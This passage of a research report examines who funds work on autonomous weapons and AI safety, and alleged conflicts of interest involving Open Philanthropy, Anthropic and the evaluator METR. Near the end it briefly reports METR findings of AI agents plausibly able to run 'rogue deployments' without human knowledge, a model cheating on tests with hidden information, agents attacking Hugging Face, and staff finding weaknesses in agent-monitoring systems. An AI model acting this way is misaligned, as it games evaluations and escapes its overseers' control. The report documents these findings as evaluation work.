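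The campaign also makes grants to its members. In the year to March 2025 it gave them $232,280 for national projects in 26 countries and several regional and thematic projects. The national projects therefore received less than $9,000 per country on average. Much of the money paid for advocacy, such as asking members of parliament to sign a pledge, but some paid for research. In Finland, for example, a member organisation co-published a paper on the effects of an arms race in autonomous weapons.

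Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm, tracks the positions of all 193 UN member states. Of the 58 states that sent their views on autonomous weapons to the UN Secretary-General, it counted 47 that supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The campaign has an interest in a high count and is open about it, and readers can check the figure against the submissions.

### The Future of Life Institute

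The Future of Life Institute has worked on both autonomous weapons and existential risk since its early days. Elon Musk's $10 million gift of January 2015 paid for most of its first grants. The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015) reports that the institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now puts the first round at $6.5 million.

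One of the 37 projects was about weapons. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That was about 2% of the money, whichever total is right. A new AI research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million, 11 times as much.

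Roff's partner was Article 36, a British organisation that now sits on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* describes a plan to develop the concept and build a dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons. A small part of the money from one of the first large gifts to AI safety therefore reached people close to the treaty campaign.

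The institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports that the institute sold the tokens for about $500 million, and that Buterin had expected it to sell no more than $10 million to $25 million worth. He has since said that he is no longer closely aligned with the institute, because it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. If that account is right, the institute changed direction against its largest donor's wishes, which it could do because his gift was unconditional and already paid.

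The Future of Life Institute has funded itself mostly from reserves since then. In 2024 it spent $17 million, about half of it on grants, and received $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of its *Finances* page. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants. Its *Financial Statements* for that year record that one donor accounted for 99% of revenue, and that $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. (This is a different body from the grantmaker Lightcone Commons.) The institute says on the current version of its *Finances* page that it covered the gap between income and spending from funds that work as an endowment. The foundation therefore probably holds money that the institute already regarded as its own, including what is left of Buterin's gift, though this is not stated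 in the accounts.

The institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. It names Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would turn down. It is therefore one of the few organizations in the weapons debate with a large budget and no income from a state or an arms company.

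The share of that budget spent on autonomous weapons work is unknown. The Future of Life Institute says in its *Annual Report 2024* (2026) that this work "expanded significantly" that year. Its staff took part in conferences in Sierra Leone and Vienna and wrote a guide to the subject for diplomats, but the report doesn't give the cost. The institute spent $17.6 million in 2025, excluding grants and administration. If a tenth of that went to autonomous weapons work (a hypothetical share), the amount would be $1.76 million, more than Stop Killer Robots received in its first five months as an independent body.

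### States that pay for disarmament research

Diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons rely on a few specialist institutes, and states pay for much of the institutes' work. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) received $12 million from 44 donors in 2025, according to its *Funding and support*. The donors included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. UNIDIR also accepts money from foundations, companies and individuals, and receives a modest amount from the UN's regular budget. Its work covers much more than AI, so the total is a poor measure of spending on autonomous weapons.

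This is stakeholder funding, but UNIDIR has so many donors that no single state can easily impose its view, and the donors disagree with one another about weapons. The more likely danger is that UNIDIR is too cautious, because an institute that needs money from the United States, Russia and China has a reason to avoid conclusions that would offend any of them. UNIDIR says it needs $16.9 million, well above its donor income for 2025. This argument rests on incentives, and showing that UNIDIR actually avoids such conclusions would require comparing drafts with published reports or interviewing staff.

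The main funder of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is the Swedish government, which gives it an annual grant. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) describes it as an independent institute, set up in 1966, that works from open sources. Sweden has its own arms industry, so its grant is also stakeholder funding, though a country of its size has less at stake in a weapons treaty than the largest military powers do.

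### Defence money in think tanks

In the United States, the Quincy Institute has compiled what it calls the first publicly available database of think tank funding. Quincy's own founding donors in 2019 included foundations linked to the financier George Soros and the industrialist Charles Koch. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains that the authors chose to track funding from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors partly because Quincy opposes an "overly militarized" American foreign policy, from which it believes contractors and many foreign governments benefit.

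The authors started from a published ranking of influential think tanks and replaced the foreign ones with American foreign policy institutes to reach a list of 50. They went through these institutes' annual reports and donor lists for 2019 to 2023. Their search for contractors covered the 100 largest defence companies and nine others, including Palantir. Many think tanks publish only a range for each gift, so the authors counted the lower end of the range. A donor listed at "$100,000 and above" counts as $100,000, even if it gave $1 million.

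By this method, the US government gave the 50 think tanks at least $1.49 billion over the five years. RAND received $1.4 billion of this, or about 94%. RAND runs research centres for the federal government, so this income is closer to payment for commissioned work than to a donation. It refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Defense Department. This protects it from influence by the makers of autonomous weapons, but it still depends on the weapons' main American buyer. The database excludes foundations, so it does not cover Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND.

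Contractors gave at least $34.7 million, about $7 million a year. Northrop Grumman gave the most, $5.6 million, followed by Lockheed Martin with $2.6 million. Three recipients received about 60% of the total: the Atlantic Council ($10.2 million), the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS ($6.6 million), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS ($4.1 million). CNAS and CSIS both work on military AI. On average, contractors gave CNAS about $1.3 million a year and CSIS about $0.8 million. These sums cover every subject the two institutes study, and judging how much each institute depends on contractors would also require knowing its total budget.

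Contractors' cash is only part of what the two institutes receive from interested parties. In early 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, announced a partnership with CSIS to create language models for war games and military advice. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private study of an arms control arrangement that hindered the United Arab Emirates' plans to import drones. CNAS's chief executive at the time had sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The study falls outside the database's five years and concerned exports rather than autonomy, but the customer had a direct interest in the policy it examined.

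The database depends on what think tanks choose to reveal, because American law does not require them to name their donors. Of the 50 think tanks, 32 publish a donor list, and 20 of those had taken money from the large contractors. The other 18 disclose almost nothing. One of them, the American Enterprise Institute, appears in the record only because a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

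Because disclosure is voluntary, ranking think tanks by recorded contractor money can also penalise the more transparent ones. CNAS and CSIS, which each score four out of five on Quincy's transparency scale, appear near the top of the table partly because they are open about their funding. An institute that took twice as much in secret would appear to have taken nothing.

Some of the clearest disclosures come from witnesses before Congress. In 2023 Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified about Replicator, a Pentagon programme to build swarms of autonomous drones. On his disclosure form he listed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, all of which had a stake in the subject. The House of Representatives requires such forms and the Senate does not, but the Quincy Institute found that many House witnesses ignore the requirement.

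Quincy accepts that donors may pick institutes that already agree with them, and says that none of the data implies causation. Its evidence of influence comes from other work, including an interview study of nuclear policy think tanks. The database shows who could have influenced research on autonomous weapons, but it does not identify which payments went to that research or whether any payment changed it.

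### Military money in university laboratories

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that military demand will change academic AI. They wrote this position paper to persuade other machine learning researchers, and it does not include amounts for military grants to universities.

The argument is that if armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, machine learning and robotics will become critical defence technologies. Governments would then want to keep rivals from getting them, so they might restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom laboratories hire. Governments would also direct more of their academic funding to dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. For example, the same navigation method can guide a warehouse vehicle or an armed one.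 Companies with AI expertise would face similar pressure to take defence contracts.

Simmons-Edler and his co-authors rely partly on data collected by others, most of it from China. By 2021 an estimated 48 Chinese universities were working on uncrewed or autonomous underwater vehicles. The United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons and barred some Chinese researchers from entering the country. They also predict that universities in many other countries will probably join weapons programmes within a decade, but they offer no trend in grants to support the prediction. One could test it by recording each year what share of AI departments' income comes from defence agencies, and whether the topics of their papers change with it.

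In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries protested against a new department at KAIST, a South Korean university, that merged academic and military research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that military grants currently receive less scrutiny than industry money. They ask universities to treat military grants as many already treat industry money, with ethics training and administrative oversight. They do not want universities to refuse all defence money, which they say has long supported academic work without much threat to academic freedom.

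### Founders Pledge and other philanthropic grants

A few philanthropic funders have treated military AI as a cause in its own right. In 2022, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth, published its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. The report's summary concluded that the risks of AI-enabled warfare were "under-studied and under-funded".

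The report gives three reasons. First, the largest organisations in the field concentrated on humanitarian harm, which left strategic dangers neglected. For example, faster decisions could turn an accident into a war between great powers, or officers could trust a faulty warning system during a nuclear crisis. Second, the few people who studied such dangers had even less money than the humanitarian groups. Third, the report judged that the solution with the most support, a treaty ban, was not the most tractable one. Founders Pledge advised donors to support research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, which are practical arrangements between rivals that reduce the chance of misunderstanding. It also advised them to begin with the states most likely to build the weapons rather than wait for every country to agree.

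Its grants followed this advice. Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* describes a grant to CNAS for a one-year project on an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which could set guidelines as countries deploy more autonomous weapons. The page gives no amount. If the money came from the organisation's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, it was at most $322,170, the fund's total grants in 2023. That is less than a quarter of what contractors gave CNAS in an average year. Members of Founders Pledge also gave $160,000 for unofficial talks between American and Chinese scholars, held in Beijing in October 2023.

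Founders Pledge returned to the subject in 2026. Its research director, Matt Lerner, argues in *What happens when war gets automated?* that autonomous weapons are still worth acting on and are now a permanent part of war. He points to the US military's new Autonomous Warfare Command, drones in Ukraine, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He also reports that a forecast cited in the 2022 report failed. The forecast was of the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and none had occurred by then.

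Lerner does not revisit the 2022 judgement that the field is under-funded, so it should not be used to describe the field in 2026. He writes that Founders Pledge paid for US–China talks on AI that preceded a commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The talks may have helped, but the order of events doesn't show that they did, and his article appears on a page that asks for donations.

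Coefficient Giving's role is less clear. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it helped pay for the 2015 grants and listed Roff's study among the projects. Counting its later grants on military AI in its public database would give only a minimum, because the database is incomplete. Without such a count, there is no figure to support a claim that Coefficient neglects military AI.

### How small is the share?

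AI safety philanthropy probably gives little to work on autonomous weapons, as people on several sides of the dispute assume. But the published figures support this less firmly than one might expect.

| Money | Period | Total | Part for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's first grants | 2015 | $6.5–7 million | $136,000 |
| Future of Life Institute's spending | 2025 | $46.2 million | No figure |
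| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund | 2023 | $322,170 | Probably one grant, amount not given |
| Income of Stop Killer Robots | August–December 2025 | CHF 1.2 million | All or nearly all |
| Donors' support for UNIDIR | 2025 | $12 million | No figure |
| Contractors' gifts to CNAS and CSIS | 2019–2023 | At least $10.7 million | No figure |
| US government money for RAND | 2019–2023 | $1.4 billion | No figure |

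A share can be calculated only for the 2015 grants, which are more than ten years old. A single large programme at the Future of Life Institute could change the share for 2025.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also write that autonomous weapons have "of late" received less attention than the risks of superintelligent AI, although the danger from weapons is nearer and depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They support the comparison with examples, not a count of papers, grants or news stories. One example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The institute had also drawn attention to autonomous weapons in an earlier open letter opposing them, which the paper cites elsewhere. Even a reliable count showing that weapons receive less attention than superintelligence would not show that superintelligence had taken attention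 away from them.

### Strategy as the explanation

If the share is small, funders may have judged that their money would do more good elsewhere. They could argue that states already work on autonomous weapons, that a treaty looks hard to achieve, and that other risks look larger.

The diplomatic record supports the second point best. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. A resolution on autonomous weapons won 164 votes that year and 166 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots reports that another won 163 on 29 October 2026, but formal negotiations had still not begun, and the campaign was calling on states to agree a mandate for them. A donor who decided in 2022 that a ban was unlikely to succeed has little reason so far to regret that decision. Simmons-Edler and his co-authors, who would prefer a ban, also write that the time to discuss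 a full one "seems increasingly in the past".

The claim that states already act is weaker. Governments have voted for resolutions and held conferences, including one in Vienna in April 2024 that 144 states attended, but these do not fund research. The treaty campaign received almost nothing from governments in the two years for which it published a full breakdown of its revenue. States do fund UNIDIR, but it says it needs more money than it gets. Governments' diplomatic activity is therefore a poor reason for a funder to rule out the whole subject.

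A donor who thinks advanced AI could end humanity may see a weapon that kills thousands as a smaller risk. Founders Pledge accepted much of this reasoning but still recommended the subject, because it thought autonomous weapons could help start a great power war or a nuclear war. Strategy can therefore explain why a funder would refuse to support a ban, but it does not easily explain why one would refuse to fund research on military AI in general. Founders Pledge rated strategic risk research both important and neglected, so it should attract money under the effective altruist test described earlier.

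### Interest as the explanation

A less flattering explanation is that funders and the people they fund want to stay on good terms with national security officials. AI governance groups need these officials to take their warnings about advanced AI seriously, and a group that criticizes the Pentagon's weapons may lose access to them. A funder who shares this worry could prefer subjects on which officials welcome advice, without putting that preference in writing.

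Founders Pledge's grants fit the interest explanation as well as the strategic one. It passed over the treaty campaign and funded CNAS, an institute with contractor money and close ties to the defence establishment. But anyone who sincerely wanted the United States to adopt an incidents agreement would also choose an institute that American officials listen to. Founders Pledge published its reasons, which gives the strategic explanation documentary support in this case. The grant records and accounts contain no comparable evidence for the interest explanation.

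The Future of Life Institute is a partial test of the interest explanation. It takes no government money and has large reserves, so it can annoy defence officials with little financial risk. As the explanation predicts, it campaigns openly for a treaty on autonomous weapons. However, its leaders may also think a treaty is more likely than Founders Pledge does. One organisation is not enough evidence to settle the matter, especially as the institute supported work on weapons in 2015, long before Buterin's gift gave it this freedom.

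The 2015 grants also count slightly against the interest explanation, because the share for weapons was already about 2% when AI safety was a tiny field with little standing in Washington to protect. Dated records, such as a grantmaker's notes on a rejected weapons proposal, would be more direct evidence. It would also help to know whether governance groups dropped the subject soon after they began advising a defence ministry, while similar groups without that role kept working on it.

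Both explanations assume that funders turned down good proposals for research on weapons, but they may have received few. In 2015 about 12% of applicants to the Future of Life Institute won a grant. If, hypothetically, six applicants had proposed work on weapons and only Roff had won a grant, their success rate would have been 17%, which is above the average. Founders Pledge also reported a shortage of talent in the study of strategic risks. If few people are trained to do the work, a funder who wanted to spend much more on military AI research would first have to pay for training.

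## Reported conflicts of interest among grantmakers, AI companies and evaluators

A conflict of interest exists when someone's financial or personal interest could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Two disputed examples in AI safety are Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and the funding of the evaluator METR. In each case, critics allege a series of connections leading from a donor to a compromised decision. People involved have published or confirmed some of these connections. Others are estimated from partial information or rest only on the critic's word.

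### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended on this partnership more than on anything the money would pay for. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists the grant on its website.

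Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Karnofsky, now her husband, also works. Anthropic did not exist in 2017, so these later jobs cannot explain the grant.

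Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI research organisation, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Some of its advisers worked at OpenAI, and it did not say which advisers it had asked, so OpenAI's own researchers may have helped to recommend OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. It disclosed its ties to OpenAI but did not describe any recusal, and OpenAI staff reviewed the text before publication.

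Open Philanthropy had no obvious financial interest in the result, since a donation to a non-profit doesn't buy shares. It said it made this grant much larger than its others in the field because it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Showing that the personal ties changed the decision would require evidence that Open Philanthropy would have rejected a similar lab run by strangers, or given it less.

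Critics and defenders also disagree about what the grant did. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender who had looked at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda. The defender added that influence on a board is hard to prove and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. The claim that the board seat gave Karnofsky influence over safety therefore rests mostly on private recollection.

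The claim that the grant sped up AI is also unproven. The defender thought there was practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The defender thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. A critic in the same discussion replied that frontier research is partly luck, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that would attract investors.

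On those figures, $30 million buys 30 draws, which would give an organisation with no other money about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one breakthrough. For an organisation that already had $300 million, the extra $30 million would raise the chance from about 95% to 96%. The critic accepted that the effect must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. The defender replied that OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, at least in theory, and that investors often pay for smaller signs of progress than a breakthrough.

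This defence weakens the other half of the case. If OpenAI had little need for the $30 million, the grant could have done little to speed up AI, but it also could have given Karnofsky little leverage. By the defender's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI invited Open Philanthropy to join and was relaxed about a refusal. Karnofsky would still have had a director's vote and regular contact with the leadership, but it is harder to argue that he needed $30 million to get them.

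### The September 2026 allegation about METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. On 14 September the writer Kevin Bass replied in a post he described as an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on the value of Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, because the foundation pays for much of AI safety. He concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which said it had not verified the claims.

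| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares are in their foundation | Documented: Moskovitz has said so |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | Estimated: $7.7 billion was a ceiling in May 2026 |
| The foundation pays for Coefficient Giving's grants | Documented: it is the founding partner and main source of money |
| Coefficient Giving or the foundation pays METR directly | Not documented: METR's donor list names neither |
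| Coefficient Giving's money reached METR through RAND | Alleged by another critic |
| METR softens its assessments to protect the shares | Alleged: Bass's post gives no example |

Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth at most $7.72 billion at the $965 billion valuation of the company's May 2026 funding round. Bass wrote that the shares were worth "more than $7.7 billion", which treats Forbes's upper limit as a minimum. Forbes's earlier estimate of $500 million, from November 2025, suggests a smaller stake. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, $500 million would be about 0.13% of the company, and a stake of that size would have been worth roughly $1.3 billion in May. The real share could well be larger, since Anthropic may have been worth less in November than in February.

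Bass also compared the $500 million estimate with the $7.7 billion ceiling to show rapid growth. Part of that fifteenfold rise comes from comparing two different kinds of estimate. Anthropic's valuation rose about two and a half times between February and May.

His claim that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio is also doubtful. Protos found that Good Ventures Foundation reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing, which almost certainly covers a period before the May valuation. The filing lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments together, so it does not name Anthropic. If the foundation's other assets had kept their value, even a $7.7 billion stake would have been about 45% of the total. The foundation would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed, but it would still have billions to give away.

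### How much of the money reached METR

The link between Coefficient Giving and METR is the weakest in Bass's chain. METR's published list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. The list ends with "many others", so their absence doesn't prove that they gave nothing, but no published record gives an amount from either funder.

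Moskovitz's money could have reached METR indirectly. Open Philanthropy granted about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming a separate organisation in 2023. More recent argument is mostly about RAND. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that $10 million of METR's latest funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. Gyges suspects that the programme had few other plausible recipients and that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits to having no proof. METR also benefits from recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which Moskovitz contributed in 2026, so some of his money could have reached METR that way too.

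METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED. In October 2024 the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint METR and RAND project, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. If the $10 million from RAND was part of that sum, it made up about 14%.

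Protos's figure of $142 million a year is $71 million doubled. Doubling it assumes that METR will raise as much again in the next six months, and that donors promised the money for six months' work. Donors often spread a commitment over several years. If the $71 million covered three years, for example, it would provide about $24 million a year.

Moskovitz answered the allegation by saying, "our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Berger wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which he runs. Both replies are relevant but incomplete, because a foundation whose shares rise has more to give, and so do the grantmakers it funds, even if nobody becomes richer. On a different part of the charge, METR's conflict policy states that METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it aims for broad and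 independent funding.

The incentive Bass describes is real but probably small for METR. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $770 million on paper at the May ceiling. If the foundation gave away 5% of its assets each year and 1% of that went to METR (both invented figures), METR would lose less than $400,000 a year. This calculation leaves out that METR staff might also care about money for their friends' organisations or for the whole field. Still, a company that dislikes a report has much quicker ways to hurt METR than through the share price.

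### What METR's rules remove

METR has several rules to protect its judgement. They deal well with direct payments and less well with everything else.

| METR's practice | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no payment from companies for risk assessments | Fees that a company could stop after a bad report | Need for permission to test models and see internal records |
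| Refuses donations made or directed by frontier AI company employees | Gifts from people whose pay and shares depend on a company | Gifts from outside investors and from foundations that hold shares |
| Discloses conflicts it has not removed | None, though readers can allow for them | The conflicts themselves |
| Accepts free use of models | None | Reliance on companies for something METR would otherwise have to buy |

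METR's rule on employee donations used to be looser. In 2025 it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. Employees could therefore have given up to about $35 million of the $71 million. The change matters because Anthropic's staff now have a great deal of money to give away. The stricter rule would not stop a grant from Moskovitz's foundation, because he is an investor, not an employee.

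Other evaluators set different limits. Transluce, a non-profit that also tests AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Transluce would have met METR's old limit of half but could not meet the new ban. Its disclosure shows a greater dependence on Anthropic's staff than anyone has documented for METR.

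Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly for their work, as clients do in older industries. An evaluator with many paying clients would need less money from philanthropists. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small assessors can come to depend on a few companies, a problem METR avoids by refusing fees. It cites research showing that such dependence tilted financial auditors' findings towards what managers wanted, and the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it.

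Free model use is harder to judge. METR says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are close to money, since they are the main thing these companies sell. METR cannot pay salaries with tokens, and Gyges is confident that it would never resell them. But if METR used, hypothetically, $5 million worth of tokens in a year, it would have to raise that much to replace them. METR could reduce this dependence by buying tokens for models sold to the public, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the company declined to share.

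### Jobs and friendships

Funding rules do not cover careers either. METR competes for staff with AI companies, which can pay more. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The standard's checklist has a question about whether any staff on an evaluation also work for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor, but none about recent jobs or pending offers.

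Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that one of its assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company in autumn 2026. METR could still answer "No" to the checklist question. The conflict was public, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. He also names a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was then credited in a report evaluating that company. For comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

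METR has also acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. This standard is fair for a financial audit, but applying it strictly to AI evaluation might exclude many of the people who currently know enough to test frontier models. METR has not always claimed to be an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude.

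### Who controls access

Rules about money and jobs don't remove evaluators' need for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, with no uniform set of rules.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* gives the most detailed account of how companies have used this power. Two people familiar with the talks, whom Reuters did not name, said that as late as 5 October 2026 both companies wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, despite having promised them editorial independence in September. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

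The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. The companies have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but a technical detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

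On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. The right to disclose this is valuable because it makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

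These terms protect a report once METR is writing it, but they do not guarantee that METR will write the next one. Protos described an agreement announced in September as lasting eight weeks, and an evaluator on a short agreement has to think about renewal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can remove METR.

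Anthropic's wider system for evaluators has three levels, and METR is so far the only one at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish their results. If Anthropic decides who moves up, a new evaluator has a reason to please the company in its first reports, while it still needs that permission. A legal right of access, with a public body choosing the evaluator, would remove much of this pressure, whereas more donations to METR would not.

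### METR's findings as evidence of bias

Grant records and contracts can show that someone had an interest and an opportunity to act on it. Establishing bias also requires evidence that the interest changed their judgement. For METR, the best available evidence is its published work, especially findings that were unwelcome to the companies.

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. Companies that sell coding tools can't have welcomed this result. But the developers were working on their own open-source projects, so the study probably needed no access to a company's internal systems. The study shows that METR will publish bad news for the industry when little access is at stake.

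METR relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for internal models and non-public information when it wrote its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence was published. METR still published an alarming conclusion, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence, if any, the companies kept out.

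METR has also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult tests by using hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. These findings suggest that METR is not generally reluctant to criticise AI companies, but they are weak evidence against Bass's narrower charge, because an evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic's shares would have no reason to spare Anthropic's main rival.

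In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new weaknesses. The similarity is mildly reassuring. Comparing the number of weaknesses would be unfair, because two people tested OpenAI's system and one person tested only part of Anthropic's. Anthropic may also have been glad to learn about faults it could fix.

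A finding that Anthropic's main safety claims were wrong would harm the company much more, and METR's reviews of those claims have been milder. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible, with access to both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). A year later, Mowshowitz wrote that METR doubted the method of another Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. METR may have softened its verdict, or the verdict may be accurate. To help decide which, an evaluator with no connection to Anthropic's investors would need to examine the same evidence.

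Bass's theory is difficult to test against any of these findings. He says that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, which would explain favourable reports. He also says that warnings about AI create hype for Anthropic's models and money for the people who issue the warnings, which would explain unfavourable ones. Because the theory predicts both results, neither supports it. To make it testable, Bass would have to say in advance which kind of report would count against it.

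Comparing drafts could reveal a changed judgement more directly, and METR has published something close to this. In spring 2026 it wrote two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated AI research. One assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains the main differences in an appendix. In the updated review, METR does not criticise how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it recommends better staff surveys, with larger samples and more detailed answer options. Readers can therefore check whether METR softened its judgement because Anthropic improved its report or without giving a reason. They cannot see the private discussions between the two organisations, where any pressure would most likely have occurred.

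## Reported influence through fellowships and think tanks

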